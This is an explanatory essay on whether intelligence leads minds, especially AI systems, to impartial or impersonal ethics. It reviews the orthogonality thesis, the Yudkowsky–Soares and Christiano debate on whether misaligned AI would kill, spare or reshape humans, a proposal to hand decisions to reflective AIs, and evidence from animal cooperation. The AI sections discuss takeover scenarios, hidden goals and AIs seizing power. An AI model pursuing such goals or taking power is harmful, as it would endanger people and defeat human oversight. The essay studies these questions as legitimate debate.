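Neither Barnett nor Greenblatt, the two main disputants, treated intelligence as sufficient for utilitarian values. Barnett emphasised training data and consciousness. Greenblatt's view of humans is closer to Sidgwick's, since he expects reflection to bring people's values closer together, but he thinks the values a mind reaches depend on its starting point. If he is right, a human and an AI could both reason well for a long time and still want different things.

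### Handing control to reflective AI systems

Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian writer and former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, wants humans to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral philosophy and revise their aims as they learn. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he argues that such systems could be more virtuous, much cleverer and much faster than people. Human evolution was not guided by morality, but developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind.

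Adelstein thinks that most of the value of the future depends on difficult questions that humans are unlikely to answer correctly, such as those in population ethics. The best world according to a critical-level view might have only about 1% of the possible value if the total view is right. If a critical-level view is right, the best world according to the total view might be worse than nothing, because it could be full of lives below the critical level. Adelstein also doubts that people would act on the right answer even if they had it. He thinks they would probably refuse to bring about the world of the repugnant conclusion, even if they learned that they ought to.

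Adelstein would not hand over control to an intelligent system without strong evidence that it isn't secretly pursuing other goals. He also wants it to have stable preferences, be willing to change its mind for good reasons, do well at philosophy, and have a record of good decisions when less was at stake. Forethought's summary of an interview with him lists "Why smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values" as a topic. His hopes depend on combining intelligence with a desire to find out what is right and do it.

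Adelstein doesn't assume that reflection will lead everyone to an impersonal view, either. If there are no moral truths to find, he wants AI systems to act on a compromise between the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. He illustrates this with a parliament in which totalists hold 50% of the seats, supporters of some person-affecting view hold 30%, and critical-level theorists hold 20%. The numbers aren't a forecast, but even though he is a committed utilitarian, he imagines a sizeable minority still holding person-affecting views after ideal reflection.

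He thinks such a compromise might let humans keep control of the solar system while distant space is used to create as many happy digital minds as possible. He expects this to suit many people who hold person-affecting views, since some versions favour creating many happy people who are psychologically continuous with existing people. Narveson's version gives no reason to create happy people without that continuity.

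### Whether ethics improves with intelligence

The economist Scott Sumner thinks more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical, and he is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue when AI systems become smarter than humans. Peter McCluskey describes this view in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* and splits it into two claims. The first is that the world will belong to agents that cooperate with each other and have an ethics at least as advanced as ours. He gives this a probability of more than 90%, and adds that the trend may go back to the single cells that combined into larger organisms. The second is that those agents will also cooperate with humans, and he is much less confident of that.

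His main reason is that we judge the growth of moral concern by our current moral standards, so a passing fashion would look as much like progress as a real improvement. He mentions that adults have increasingly restricted children's freedom to wander during his lifetime, like zookeepers who care more about the animals' safety than their happiness. He can imagine AI systems treating humans this way.

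McCluskey also suggests looking at how people treat cats and chickens. Most people seem to know about the ethical problems of factory farming, but cost appears to influence their behaviour much more than moral insight. His impression is that greater wealth makes people treat animals slightly better and that greater intelligence doesn't. He offers no data for this, but if he is right, economic growth may explain most of Sumner's trend.

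The trend Sumner describes, if it is real, is towards caring about more of the beings that already exist, such as foreigners and farm animals. It includes no similar growth of concern for beings who might never exist, so it isn't a trend towards impersonal ethics. If anything, the declining wish for children that Barnett describes suggests that people can become more inclusive while becoming less interested in creating new people.

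### From impartiality to impersonal ethics

The philosophical argument has the same gap. Sidgwick's principle compares the good of one individual with the good of another, and Narveson's utilitarian can accept it fully. He counts every existing person equally but still sees no gain in creating a happy person.

In the example of the ten beings, universal benevolence implies that none of the ten matters more than another. To conclude that it should replace them, an agent must also assume that failing to create the 10,000 would be a loss, even though nobody would suffer it. A person-affecting agent rejects that assumption.

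Crisp, who used to defend something close to Sidgwick's dualism, now leans towards its utilitarian side. He imagines visiting two planets, one whose inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason and another whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish and give up their own good for others. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful, and asks how it could be rational to waste value. This argument is persuasive when everyone concerned already exists, but declining to create a happy being wastes value only if the being's happiness would have been a gain, which Narveson denied.

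The evolutionary test doesn't settle whether adding people is good or neutral, because selection could plausibly explain either belief. Singer and de Lazari-Radek expect selection to give creatures a strong desire to reproduce. A creature that thought it good to create more of its own kind would tend to leave more descendants than one that was neutral about it, so by their test the belief that adding people is good looks suspect and neutrality looks fairly safe. A defender of the impersonal view could reply that selection favours only one's own offspring, and that it also explains why we ignore possible strangers, who can't return a favour.

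One of Parfit's arguments gives this view a little support. An egoist might tell someone who neglects their future pains that it doesn't matter when a pain occurs. Parfit replied that it doesn't matter who feels it either, though he later thought this reply had some force but wasn't decisive. The egoist's point about timing is awkward for presentists, who ignore people not yet alive, but it doesn't affect necessitarians.

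Doubts about personal identity could give stronger support to impersonal ethics. Crisp has become more sympathetic to the Buddhist idea that there is no lasting self, only moments of consciousness. If that is true, it is hard to make sense of an outcome being better for someone, but it still makes sense to say that a world with more well-being is better. Crisp allows that one could still believe in a self that exists only for a moment, but this would hardly help a person-affecting agent, since nearly all future moments of experience depend on what it does now. A presentist that believed in momentary selves would have no reason to care about anything after the present moment.

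This is the most direct argument in Crisp's paper that reflection leads to a specifically impersonal ethics. But it depends on a disputed theory of the self, and Crisp says only that he finds that theory more plausible than he used to. He also thinks that when equally able philosophers disagree, the rational response is to suspend judgement. An agent that responded this way would commit to neither kind of ethics. Formal arguments that person-affecting preferences are inconsistent might also lead an agent to impersonal ethics, and they don't depend on any theory of the self.

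### From seeing a truth to acting on it

Singer and de Lazari-Radek distinguish between motivating reasons, which require a desire, and normative reasons, which don't. They suggest that partial reasons seem so strong to us because we may be thinking about what would move us rather than what we ought to do. But the distinction also counts against the prediction that intelligent agents will behave impartially. If normative reasons don't require a desire, an agent that accepts impersonal ethics can recognise a decisive reason to do what is impartially best without wanting to do it.

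The agent might also recognise other reasons that sometimes outweigh impartial ones. Parfit describes a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. Act consequentialists hold that we should always do what has the best results, so Parfit thinks they would call it wrong to save yourself. He thinks you would still have sufficient reason to do it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the stranger has the stronger claim when the case is considered impartially, and that they have already debunked the opposing intuition. Their reply therefore depends on the debunking argument, which Kahane's dilemma puts in doubt.

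Adelstein observes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change what they do. He takes this as a reason not to leave humans in charge. It is also a reason to doubt that better moral reasoning will make other minds behave better.

Philosophers distinguish caring about the good *de re*, which means caring about particular good things such as one's friends or the environment, from caring about it *de dicto*, which means wanting to do whatever is good, whatever that turns out to be. Adelstein thinks most people have little *de dicto* concern, but he hopes AI systems can be different and thinks developers could build them to have a lot of it. He approvingly quotes a document in which Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, hopes that Claude will follow the true ethics if there is one that binds all rational agents.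 If this works, training will have given the system the desire to do good, and the system will have used its intelligence only to work out what doing good involves.

One reply is that moral truths and motives are more closely connected than this. Adelstein suggests that if something is objectively worth caring about, we would care about it after ideal reflection. An agent that saw the truth and remained unmoved would therefore not be ideally reflective. But this makes the prediction harder to establish, because an ideally reflective agent must then have the right desires as well as great intelligence. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, deny that great intelligence guarantees the right desires.

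## The view that intelligence settles neither

If the orthogonality thesis is true, a mind can be brilliant without having any ethics. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the thesis under that name. An extremely intelligent AI might have only one final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

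By "intelligence" Bostrom roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This narrow definition makes the thesis much easier to defend. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so that he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He makes a similar point about moral truth. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. Adelstein may therefore be right that an ideally reflective agent would care about whatever is worth caring about, and the thesis could still be true, because a powerful planner need not be ideally reflective.

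David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. This view supports Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires that override them, or might become very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns which minds are possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal could still be very hard.

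Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Under the weak form, for any goal that isn't hopelessly hard to plan for, there could be an agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could plan how to make paperclips without special difficulty, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could use the same planning. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to remain somewhat unintelligent to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless.

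Arbital also gives a reason to expect goals to last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become benevolent, since it would then make fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists exceptions here too, such as an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. Adelstein's morally reflective AI would be something like this.

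### Agents that care about nobody

An agent may thus be neither person-affecting nor impersonal in the moral sense, because nobody's welfare matters to it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI systems now in prospect would be like this. In *Orthogonality*, a page of the supplement, they imagine a machine that wants to produce tiny cubes of titanium. It "could ace a written exam on ethics", but its answers would not affect what it did.

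Suppose this machine controls the resources of the ten beings in the earlier example. Keeping, replacing and sharing all leave it without cubes, so it would rather end the ten, create nobody and use all the resources to make cubes. A presentist and a total utilitarian disagree about replacing the ten, but both would rank this option below keeping them.

Like a total utilitarian, the machine adds up a quantity across the whole universe and gives no priority to whoever was there first. But the quantity isn't anyone's good. Evidence that an AI would maximise some total is therefore poor evidence that it would be anything like a utilitarian.

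The thesis allows for a superintelligent presentist or utilitarian just as it allows for the cube maker. It undermines the argument that intelligence by itself leads to impersonal ethics, but it gives no reason to expect indifference. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that advocates of AI safety often slide from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, which would make alignment extremely unlikely. This criticism is fair against anyone who bases a prediction on the thesis alone. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that mistake in the supplement, where they say that the thesis has no bearing on which goals are easy to instil. Their pessimism comes from a separate claim, that current training methods favour complex, weird and unintended preferences. In 2012, Bostrom had expected simple goals to be the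 easy ones to instil.

### Many ways to care about the weak

In his main reply to Christiano's case for kindness, in 2023, Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", people might well have an enjoyable future. He objected that there are a great many ways to care about the preferences of weak agents, and that few of them leave existing humans alive and well.

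An AI might, for example, grant people's wishes, which would harm all but the most careful wishers. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, but a baby has no view about whether it should grow up, so the AI would need some other way to decide. It could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour shows they want, or what they would want if they were wiser and knew more, which alignment researchers call their extrapolated volition. Soares thought a superintelligent AI could work out which of these we would consider correct, but he doubted that its own kind of caring would happen to match.

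Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation and could fulfil its desires, leave it alone, or teach it the meaning of friendship, we would teach it friendship. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to understand friendship too. One could answer that a rich civilisation would make two copies of the aliens and do both, but he was sceptical of that as well. If he is right, humans, the one known example of a kind species, actually show a wish to help others become more like themselves.

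The example of the fish shows a problem that Christiano's figures don't address. An agent with a small preference for something may still choose a nearby alternative it likes slightly better, even if no large priority competes with that preference. Suppose an AI has set aside a budget for humans, and values humans as they are at 1 and slightly altered humans at 1.01 for the same resources. It will alter them whether the budget is a trillionth of its resources or a tenth. The fixed budget therefore doesn't protect existing beings here, as it did when the stakes were high.

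### Hated help and gradual change

Christiano replied that if we tried to help some creatures and they hated what we were doing, we would normally notice and try something else. He thought that some utilitarians, if they didn't reflect, might "help" people in ways most people consider as bad as murder, but that this was an unusual feature of utilitarians. He thought most people would ask the beneficiaries, learn that they don't want to die, and leave them alive.

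Christiano imagined a weaker species discussing the arrival of humans. One of them hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a tiny bit, will let them get on with their lives. Another is sure that the humans will transform their society in a way about as bad as being murdered. Christiano found the second prediction implausible. Respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy, and he thought a helper could do that without any theory of extrapolated volition.

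Soares was describing a slower process, in which the aliens might have inconsistent preferences, accept every step of a long series of changes, and end up somewhere they would have rejected if they had seen it at the start. He compared this to letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time. Another participant asked why a helper who worried about this wouldn't leave the aliens alone, and added that caring about someone can include caring about how they would want to reflect and change, and that "doing right by" a person may mean whatever that person would mean by it.

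Christiano's reply works well against the prediction that a slightly kind AI would kill everyone, since hardly anyone's preferences are so unclear that a helper could mistake them for a wish to die. It is weaker against gradual change, because the people being changed may never object. It also depends on the AI's concern responding to what its beneficiaries want, which Soares doubted it would.

In the exchange, Soares summarised Christiano's argument as starting from about a 50% chance that another mind would care as humans do, and allowing that the peculiarities of human development might reduce this to 10% but not to 0.1%. He then said that he was "updating somewhat" towards the view that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He put the support for this at no less than one in a thousand and wasn't sure where he would end up. He had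 earlier said that he might not go above 90% confidence that the wrong kind of caring would end with people dead.

For a person-affecting agent, keeping people but altering them is acceptable only if it is better for those people. Small changes might meet that condition. But if an AI changes someone's memories, desires and character enough, it is doubtful that the original person has survived, and the alteration starts to look like gradual replacement. One participant expected that even humans optimised to suit an AI's strange tastes would still be people in the ways that mattered to him. That would be some comfort to someone who cares about humanity continuing, but much less to someone who cares about the people alive now.

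### Accidents that made humans kind

Yudkowsky's argument from contingency concerns an earlier step, how a mind comes to care about others at all. He and Soares give a version of it in *Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the supplement. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another in order to tell friends from enemies. Brains are hard to model, but our ancestors could use their own as templates and imagine being the other person. Imagining what others felt made them feel some of it themselves, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI starts without a humanlike brain, so it has to learn how people work from scratch, and it can learn that a stubbed toe hurts without feeling anything like pain.

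Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill because they evolved before our ancestors were clever enough to work out explicitly whom to help. Aliens who became good at mathematics earlier might instead have precise instincts about kinship, favouring a relative who shares 50% of their heredity over one who shares 12.5%, and feel no warmth towards strangers. Accidents of culture mattered too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God had made all human beings played a part in ending slavery, and they aren't confident that humanity would have arrived at universal moral concern by another route.

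They would be saddened but "not shocked" to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think such concern is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve synthetic problems and predict human text.

Soares's earlier essay *Niceness is unnatural* adds that kindness is only one way to get the benefits it brought our ancestors. He was answering people who hope that training among other agents will make an AI compassionate, and point out that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, presumably because others can detect them. Soares replied that an agent can also win trust by building a reputation for honesty or by letting others see how it thinks. He expected reflection to change an AI's motives further. If it is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, it might resolve the inconsistency by caring about distant people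 too, or by ceasing to care about the person in front of it.

Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, and this has a simple statistical basis. If a trait is the average of n independent causes that vary equally, its spread across minds is proportional to 1/√n. With ten causes, the spread is about a third as large as with one, so humans are less likely to be an extreme case.

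But averaging can also make low kindness more certain. If AI systems lack most of the causes on Yudkowsky's list, and nothing replaces them, there is more reason to expect that AI systems won't be kind if kindness has ten causes than if it has one. The rejoinder is therefore stronger for aliens, who also evolved, than for AI systems, for which it depends on finding causes that apply to them. Christiano thought training supplies several, and he could imagine AI systems having the same conversation in reverse, explaining to each other how silly it is to expect kindness from evolved life.

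He also accused Yudkowsky of applying a double standard. Yudkowsky expects pressure towards kindness to leave an AI with some distorted substitute, just as evolutionary pressure to eat well and reproduce left humans with ice cream and condoms. Yet by Yudkowsky's own account, similar and apparently weaker pressures left humans with kindness that lasted in circumstances very different from those it evolved in. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's kind of argument might lower the probability of a kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

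### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the dispute in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement. Their short answer is "Not in the way that matters." They suppose for the sake of argument that an AI acquires millions or billions of preferences, and that one of them leads it to spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on free people getting what they want. They still expect a bad outcome, because the AI's other preferences would distort that one. Humans who want to preserve nature might, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise the animals that insect larvae eat alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways.

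This is a good reply to Christiano's argument from messy motives, because we can't infer from that argument how an agent's other motives will lead it to treat the beings it is kind to.

The supplement also has a longer list of ways slight caring could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or move them into a simulation where the first to master the system becomes a permanent dictator. It might count all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. That last AI could have a sound person-affecting ethics, since nematodes exist and are weak, but still leave very little for humans.

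Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations, but they expect that an AI would never start to care about people in any such way. The supplement includes an edited humanity, the outcome Soares had moved towards in 2023, as one possibility among many. They do think it is possible to build the right kind of caring. With enough understanding, developers could one day make an AI that does what people mean, they think, but not by growing "giant, inscrutable AIs" in a hurry.

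The two measure the loss by more than what happens to existing people. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they describe their own values as broadly cosmopolitan. They would see a cosmic tragedy even if an AI kept some happy humans in a terrarium and used the rest of the universe for its own ends, because people could have filled the stars with "love and laughter and life". This complaint is largely impersonal, since most of the people who would have lived among the stars don't exist.

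*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a philosopher's response to the book, accepts that superintelligent AI would bring a significant chance of human extinction but gives two reasons for being less certain of it. First, developers might design such an AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Second, the AI might itself preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity, as our worthy descendant. Only the first reason would do much to reassure a person-affecting agent, because everyone alive now could die even if worthy descendants flourished.

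*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is also more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that AI systems with alien drives might still reliably reject opportunities to take power, though it considers relying on this extremely dangerous. If they did, existing people could be safe with an AI that cared about them in the wrong way or not at all.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which minds developers will build. In online discussion of the exchange, one participant objected that Soares and Christiano had argued about all possible minds, when the first very powerful AI systems will probably be developed from language models, which learn from human writing and are then trained to be helpful. Others attributed the dispute to different assumptions about what failed training produces. An AI with a distorted version of the values its developers intended may still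 have some concern for people, but an AI with an essentially arbitrary goal would have none.

Another participant thought that competition would gradually eliminate tiny amounts of caring before AI systems became good enough at making agreements to stop competing. Christiano's view that selection barely acts on such small amounts is plausible for steady spending, but less plausible for a month's delay when rivals are close.

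## What evolution and social species show

Millions of years of competition haven't removed caring from animals, though competition might remove small amounts of caring from AI systems. Biologists have long found the survival of caring in animals puzzling, because an animal that helps another usually gives something up. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes the puzzle using two types of individual. A cooperator gives up an amount c of fitness, which is roughly success in reproducing, so that another individual gains an amount b. A defector gives up nothing and helps nobody. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors always do better than cooperators and eventually replace them, even though a population of cooperators would have the highest average fitness. Cooperation therefore survives only where some further mechanism supports it.

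### How selection produces concern for others

Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread by helping copies of itself. Biologists call this kin selection. Hamilton's rule states that selection can favour helping when

r > c/b,

where r is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent. It is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. If helping costs 1 unit of fitness and gives the recipient 3, the threshold is 1/3, so selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, which is the point where the gain and the loss balance. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which have no offspring but pass on shared genes by helping the queen.

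Animals also help non-relatives that may later help them, which is direct reciprocity. Suppose that after each meeting there is a probability w that the same two individuals will meet again, so they can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in total. In a strategy called tit-for-tat, a player helps at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever its partner did last time. Two such players always help each other, and each gains (b − c)/(1 − w) overall. A defector that meets a tit-for-tat player gains b once and then nothing. Helping does better when

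(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

which simplifies to w > c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, w must be above 1/3. If w is 0.5, the two can expect two meetings, and a cooperator gains 4 while a defector gains 3. If w is 0.2, they can expect only 1.25 meetings, and a cooperator gains 2.5, so it pays to defect.

Reputation works similarly when two individuals may never meet again. Individuals help those known to be helpful, and cooperation can spread if the probability of knowing someone's reputation is greater than c/b. Nowak thinks only humans do this in its full complexity, because it takes memory, language and a lot of gossip. Partner choice also rewards generosity. Individuals who can choose whom to cooperate with will avoid stingy partners, so a generous individual gains by attracting better ones.

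All of these mechanisms direct help at individuals who already exist. A reciprocator needs a partner that can return a favour, and anyone choosing a partner must choose among existing candidates. A possible being has done no favours, has no reputation, and can never retaliate if an agent decides not to create it. An agent may still expect a being to be useful once it exists, as farming families have often expected their children to help with the work. But then the agent wants to create the being for its work, and loses that reason if the being would consume more than it produced.

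Kin selection fits this pattern less neatly. A future child will carry half of a parent's genes, just as a living child does, so selection favours having children as well as feeding them. But an animal can have many offspring because it wants sex and becomes attached to its young after birth, without ever caring about young it hasn't conceived. Some people long for children before they have any, so evolution can produce a desire for new beings. They usually want a family of their own, though, which is very different from wanting there to be as much happiness as possible.

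### Food sharing in vampire bats

Common vampire bats feed on blood and often regurgitate some for roost-mates that have failed to feed. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, Wilkinson found that sharing among wild bats depended equally and independently on relatedness and on the opportunity to return the favour. Other researchers suggested that bats fed non-relatives only because they mistook them for kin or because the hungry bats harassed them.

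To test these explanations, in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson studied 20 captive bats that were equally familiar with each other but not equally related. Over two years, they withheld food from one bat at a time and recorded which others fed it. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship. The help a bat had received from another was a better predictor of its donations to that bat than relatedness was.

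Feeding non-relatives may work as a kind of insurance for vampire bats. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* describes an experiment in which researchers fasted 14 adult females on six occasions and recorded donations from 28 possible donors. During part of the experiment, they prevented each female's past donors, including 10 close relatives, from feeding her. According to the news report *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates to ensure others will feed them later* (2015), bats that had fed non-relatives received more food from non-relatives when they needed it.

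In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) studied how strangers begin to share food. They caught 27 female bats at two distant sites in Panama, introduced them to each other, and ran 638 trials over 15 months in which a bat went hungry. Strangers that came to share food took 18 days on average to make a first donation when housed together in pairs or groups of four, but 232 days in one large group, where they could stay with old companions. New food-sharing relationships developed in only about 11% of the possible pairs.

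The bats seemed to test each other before sharing food. In 40% of the new sharing pairs, the researchers saw the bats groom each other before they saw either feed the other, compared with 12% expected by chance. Bats also groomed future donors more and more often until the first donation, and then the increase stopped. Thirteen pairs of former strangers came to feed each other, compared with about five expected by chance.

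Bats that had a choice were much more likely to feed companions they already knew. In the groups of four, food sharing appeared in 6 of 11 possible cases between familiar bats but in only 2 of 20 between strangers. In *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017) made helping riskier by trapping a hungry bat in a lit cage on the floor. The other bats then gave food less often and in smaller amounts, and they favoured close kin more. This looks like partiality towards known individuals, whereas a presentist would give strangers and companions the same weight.

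Researchers still disagree about how far reciprocity explains the bats' behaviour. In *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, Carter and Wilkinson point out that most of the evidence is correlational, and that a decisive test would show how a bat responds when a partner stops returning favours. The 2020 study didn't test this either. Whatever the explanation, the donor is responding to a particular hungry bat.

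### Rats and trapped cage-mates

*Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011) reports better-known evidence of animal concern. Once a day for 12 days, the researchers put a rat in an arena with a cage-mate trapped in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over its door. By the last days, 23 of 30 rats regularly opened it within minutes, compared with 5 of 40 in the control conditions, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat. One group of control rats also had a free cage-mate on the other side of a screen, so the presence of another rat didn't explain the difference.

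In a further test, the trapped rat could escape only into a separate arena, where the free rat couldn't reach it. All nine rats kept opening the door for a cage-mate, but they eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. Other rats faced two tubes, one holding a cage-mate and the other holding five chocolate chips. They opened both equally quickly, and in 52% of trials they left some of the chocolate for the other rat. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that the rats were acting to end distress, either the cage-mate's or their own.

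Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, doubt that the trapped rats were distressed. In their own experiment, they locked rats in a tube for four sessions and left it open in a fifth, when the rats spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. In earlier work they describe, rats that had spent ten minutes locked in a tube learned to press a lever to get back in. Rats burrow, so they may like tubes. Other researchers found that rats without previous training didn't keep opening the door if the trapped rat escaped to a distant chamber, which suggests that the free rats wanted company. When a smaller cylinder visibly distressed the trapped rat, the free rat avoided it.

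Even so, rats do seem to respond to the presence of a trapped cage-mate. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, trained rats to open a tube's door before trapping a cage-mate inside. The rats later opened the door more often and more quickly when the tube held a cage-mate than when it was empty. But the rats in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* kept opening an empty box after a series of trials with a rat inside, so habit or curiosity may have been part of the motive. *Dynamic Duos?* reports that Jamaican fruit bats showed no helping behaviour in release tests.

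Experiments with food give stronger evidence that rats respond to particular individuals. In *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor and benefit*, Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012) let 14 rats pull food towards an unrelated partner. The rats gave more to partners that had helped them than to partners that hadn't. In *The smell of hunger*, rats adjusted their help to how hungry the partner was at that moment, apparently by smell. This mechanism could not respond to a rat that might exist one day, because that rat has no smell.

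None of these experiments let an animal choose between helping an existing companion and creating a new one. Bats and rats probably can't think about possible beings. Their behaviour shows what triggers helping in social mammals, but it can't show that an animal able to consider possible beings would give them no weight.

### When animals sacrifice existing young

Males of some other species kill existing young and replace them with their own. When a male langur, an Asian monkey, takes over a group, he sometimes kills the infants that an earlier male fathered. Male lions often kill cubs after driving out a pride's previous males. A nursing mother usually doesn't conceive, so her infant's death makes her fertile sooner, and the new male can father her next one. The existing infants are usually unrelated to him, so by Hamilton's rule he gains nothing by sparing them, while an infant of his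 own would carry half his genes.

Parents sometimes sacrifice their own young too. In some eagles, the older of two chicks kills the younger and the parents don't intervene, which biologists call brood reduction. The chick that benefits already exists, but selection can also favour abandoning a whole brood to breed again, which sacrifices existing young for possible ones. Suppose a mother has one newborn with a 40% chance of surviving if she stays with it. If she abandons it, she can instead have two young next season, each with a 50% chance. She is equally related to all three, and on average 0.4 offspring survive if she stays and 1.0 if she leaves. If nothing else differs, selection favours abandoning the newborn, and the fact that it already exists doesn't count in its favour.

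Infanticide is probably the closest thing in nature to replacement, so it is a serious objection to the idea that social evolution reliably makes animals care about whoever exists. Langurs and lions live in close groups and help some of their companions, but this doesn't protect unrelated infants.

Infanticide is much weaker evidence for impersonal ethics. A male lion that kills cubs may just be hostile to young he doesn't recognise, without wanting future cubs. Killing some cubs and fathering others also doesn't increase the total number, so a total utilitarian would usually object. A male may control a pride for only a few years, so sparing another male's cubs and waiting for them to grow up could lose him much of his chance to breed. Christiano's argument concerned an agent that could spare others for a tiny fraction of its resources, and infanticide doesn't show what such an agent would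 do. It does support his fear about AI systems in a race, for which even a month's delay might be too great a disadvantage.

### Gene copies and individuals

These cases are compatible because an animal's motives need not match what selection favours. Selection is impersonal in one respect, since it favours genes that leave more copies, and a copy counts the same in any body, whether newborn or adult. But an animal's feelings are usually about individuals. In National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, the primatologist Frans de Waal suggests that the advantages and disadvantages of helping shaped its evolution long ago, and that feeling now moves the animal to help.

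Hanson (1997) suggested in *Re: Evolved Preferences* that a goal like dominating the population in the long term had so far been too abstract for genes to code, and that they instead coded for more direct values that tended to serve it, such as liking food or being attached to one's young. These feelings can persist even when they no longer spread a person's genes, as when people adopt a stranger's child and love it as their own.

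The resemblance between selection and total utilitarianism is also limited. Total utilitarianism concerns well-being, but a gene can spread even if the animals carrying it suffer all their lives. Selection also depends on relative numbers, so a gene becomes more common when its rivals leave fewer copies, even if no one is better off. A species' evolutionary history therefore doesn't give it utilitarian values, though it may influence which moral beliefs seem obvious, a premise of the debunking argument.

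### Hanson's prediction about long selection

Abstract goals may have been too difficult for genes to code in the past, but that could change. *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 Overcoming Bias post by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that enough further selection will produce descendants who know that they simply value having more descendants. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

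Hanson observes that evolution has made creatures act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments they evolved in. Humans do this through a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. He argues that in a varied and changing world, a mind that directly represents the goal of having many descendants will be better at working out how to achieve it. Such minds, biological or artificial, should therefore leave more descendants and eventually become common.

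Hanson doesn't think social rules would prevent this. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour people who please the mob, but only as a means to reproduction. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it. Hanson warns that if someone builds a useful bridge even though it reduces their own reproduction, there will be fewer people like them in future. The only way out he sees is for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thinks that would risk gradual decay and isn't worth doing.

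He later added that there may be many stable arrangements, and that in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction might also maximise other values, but he thought these would be hard to maintain for long. A reader of Overcoming Bias agreed with the general prediction but objected to the word "descendants", since genetic selection also rewards helping other relatives. The reader added that the right measure for future, non-genetic evolution is unclear. This matters because an AI might make exact copies of itself, or design successors that share its aims but none of its code, and it isn't obvious which of them it would count.

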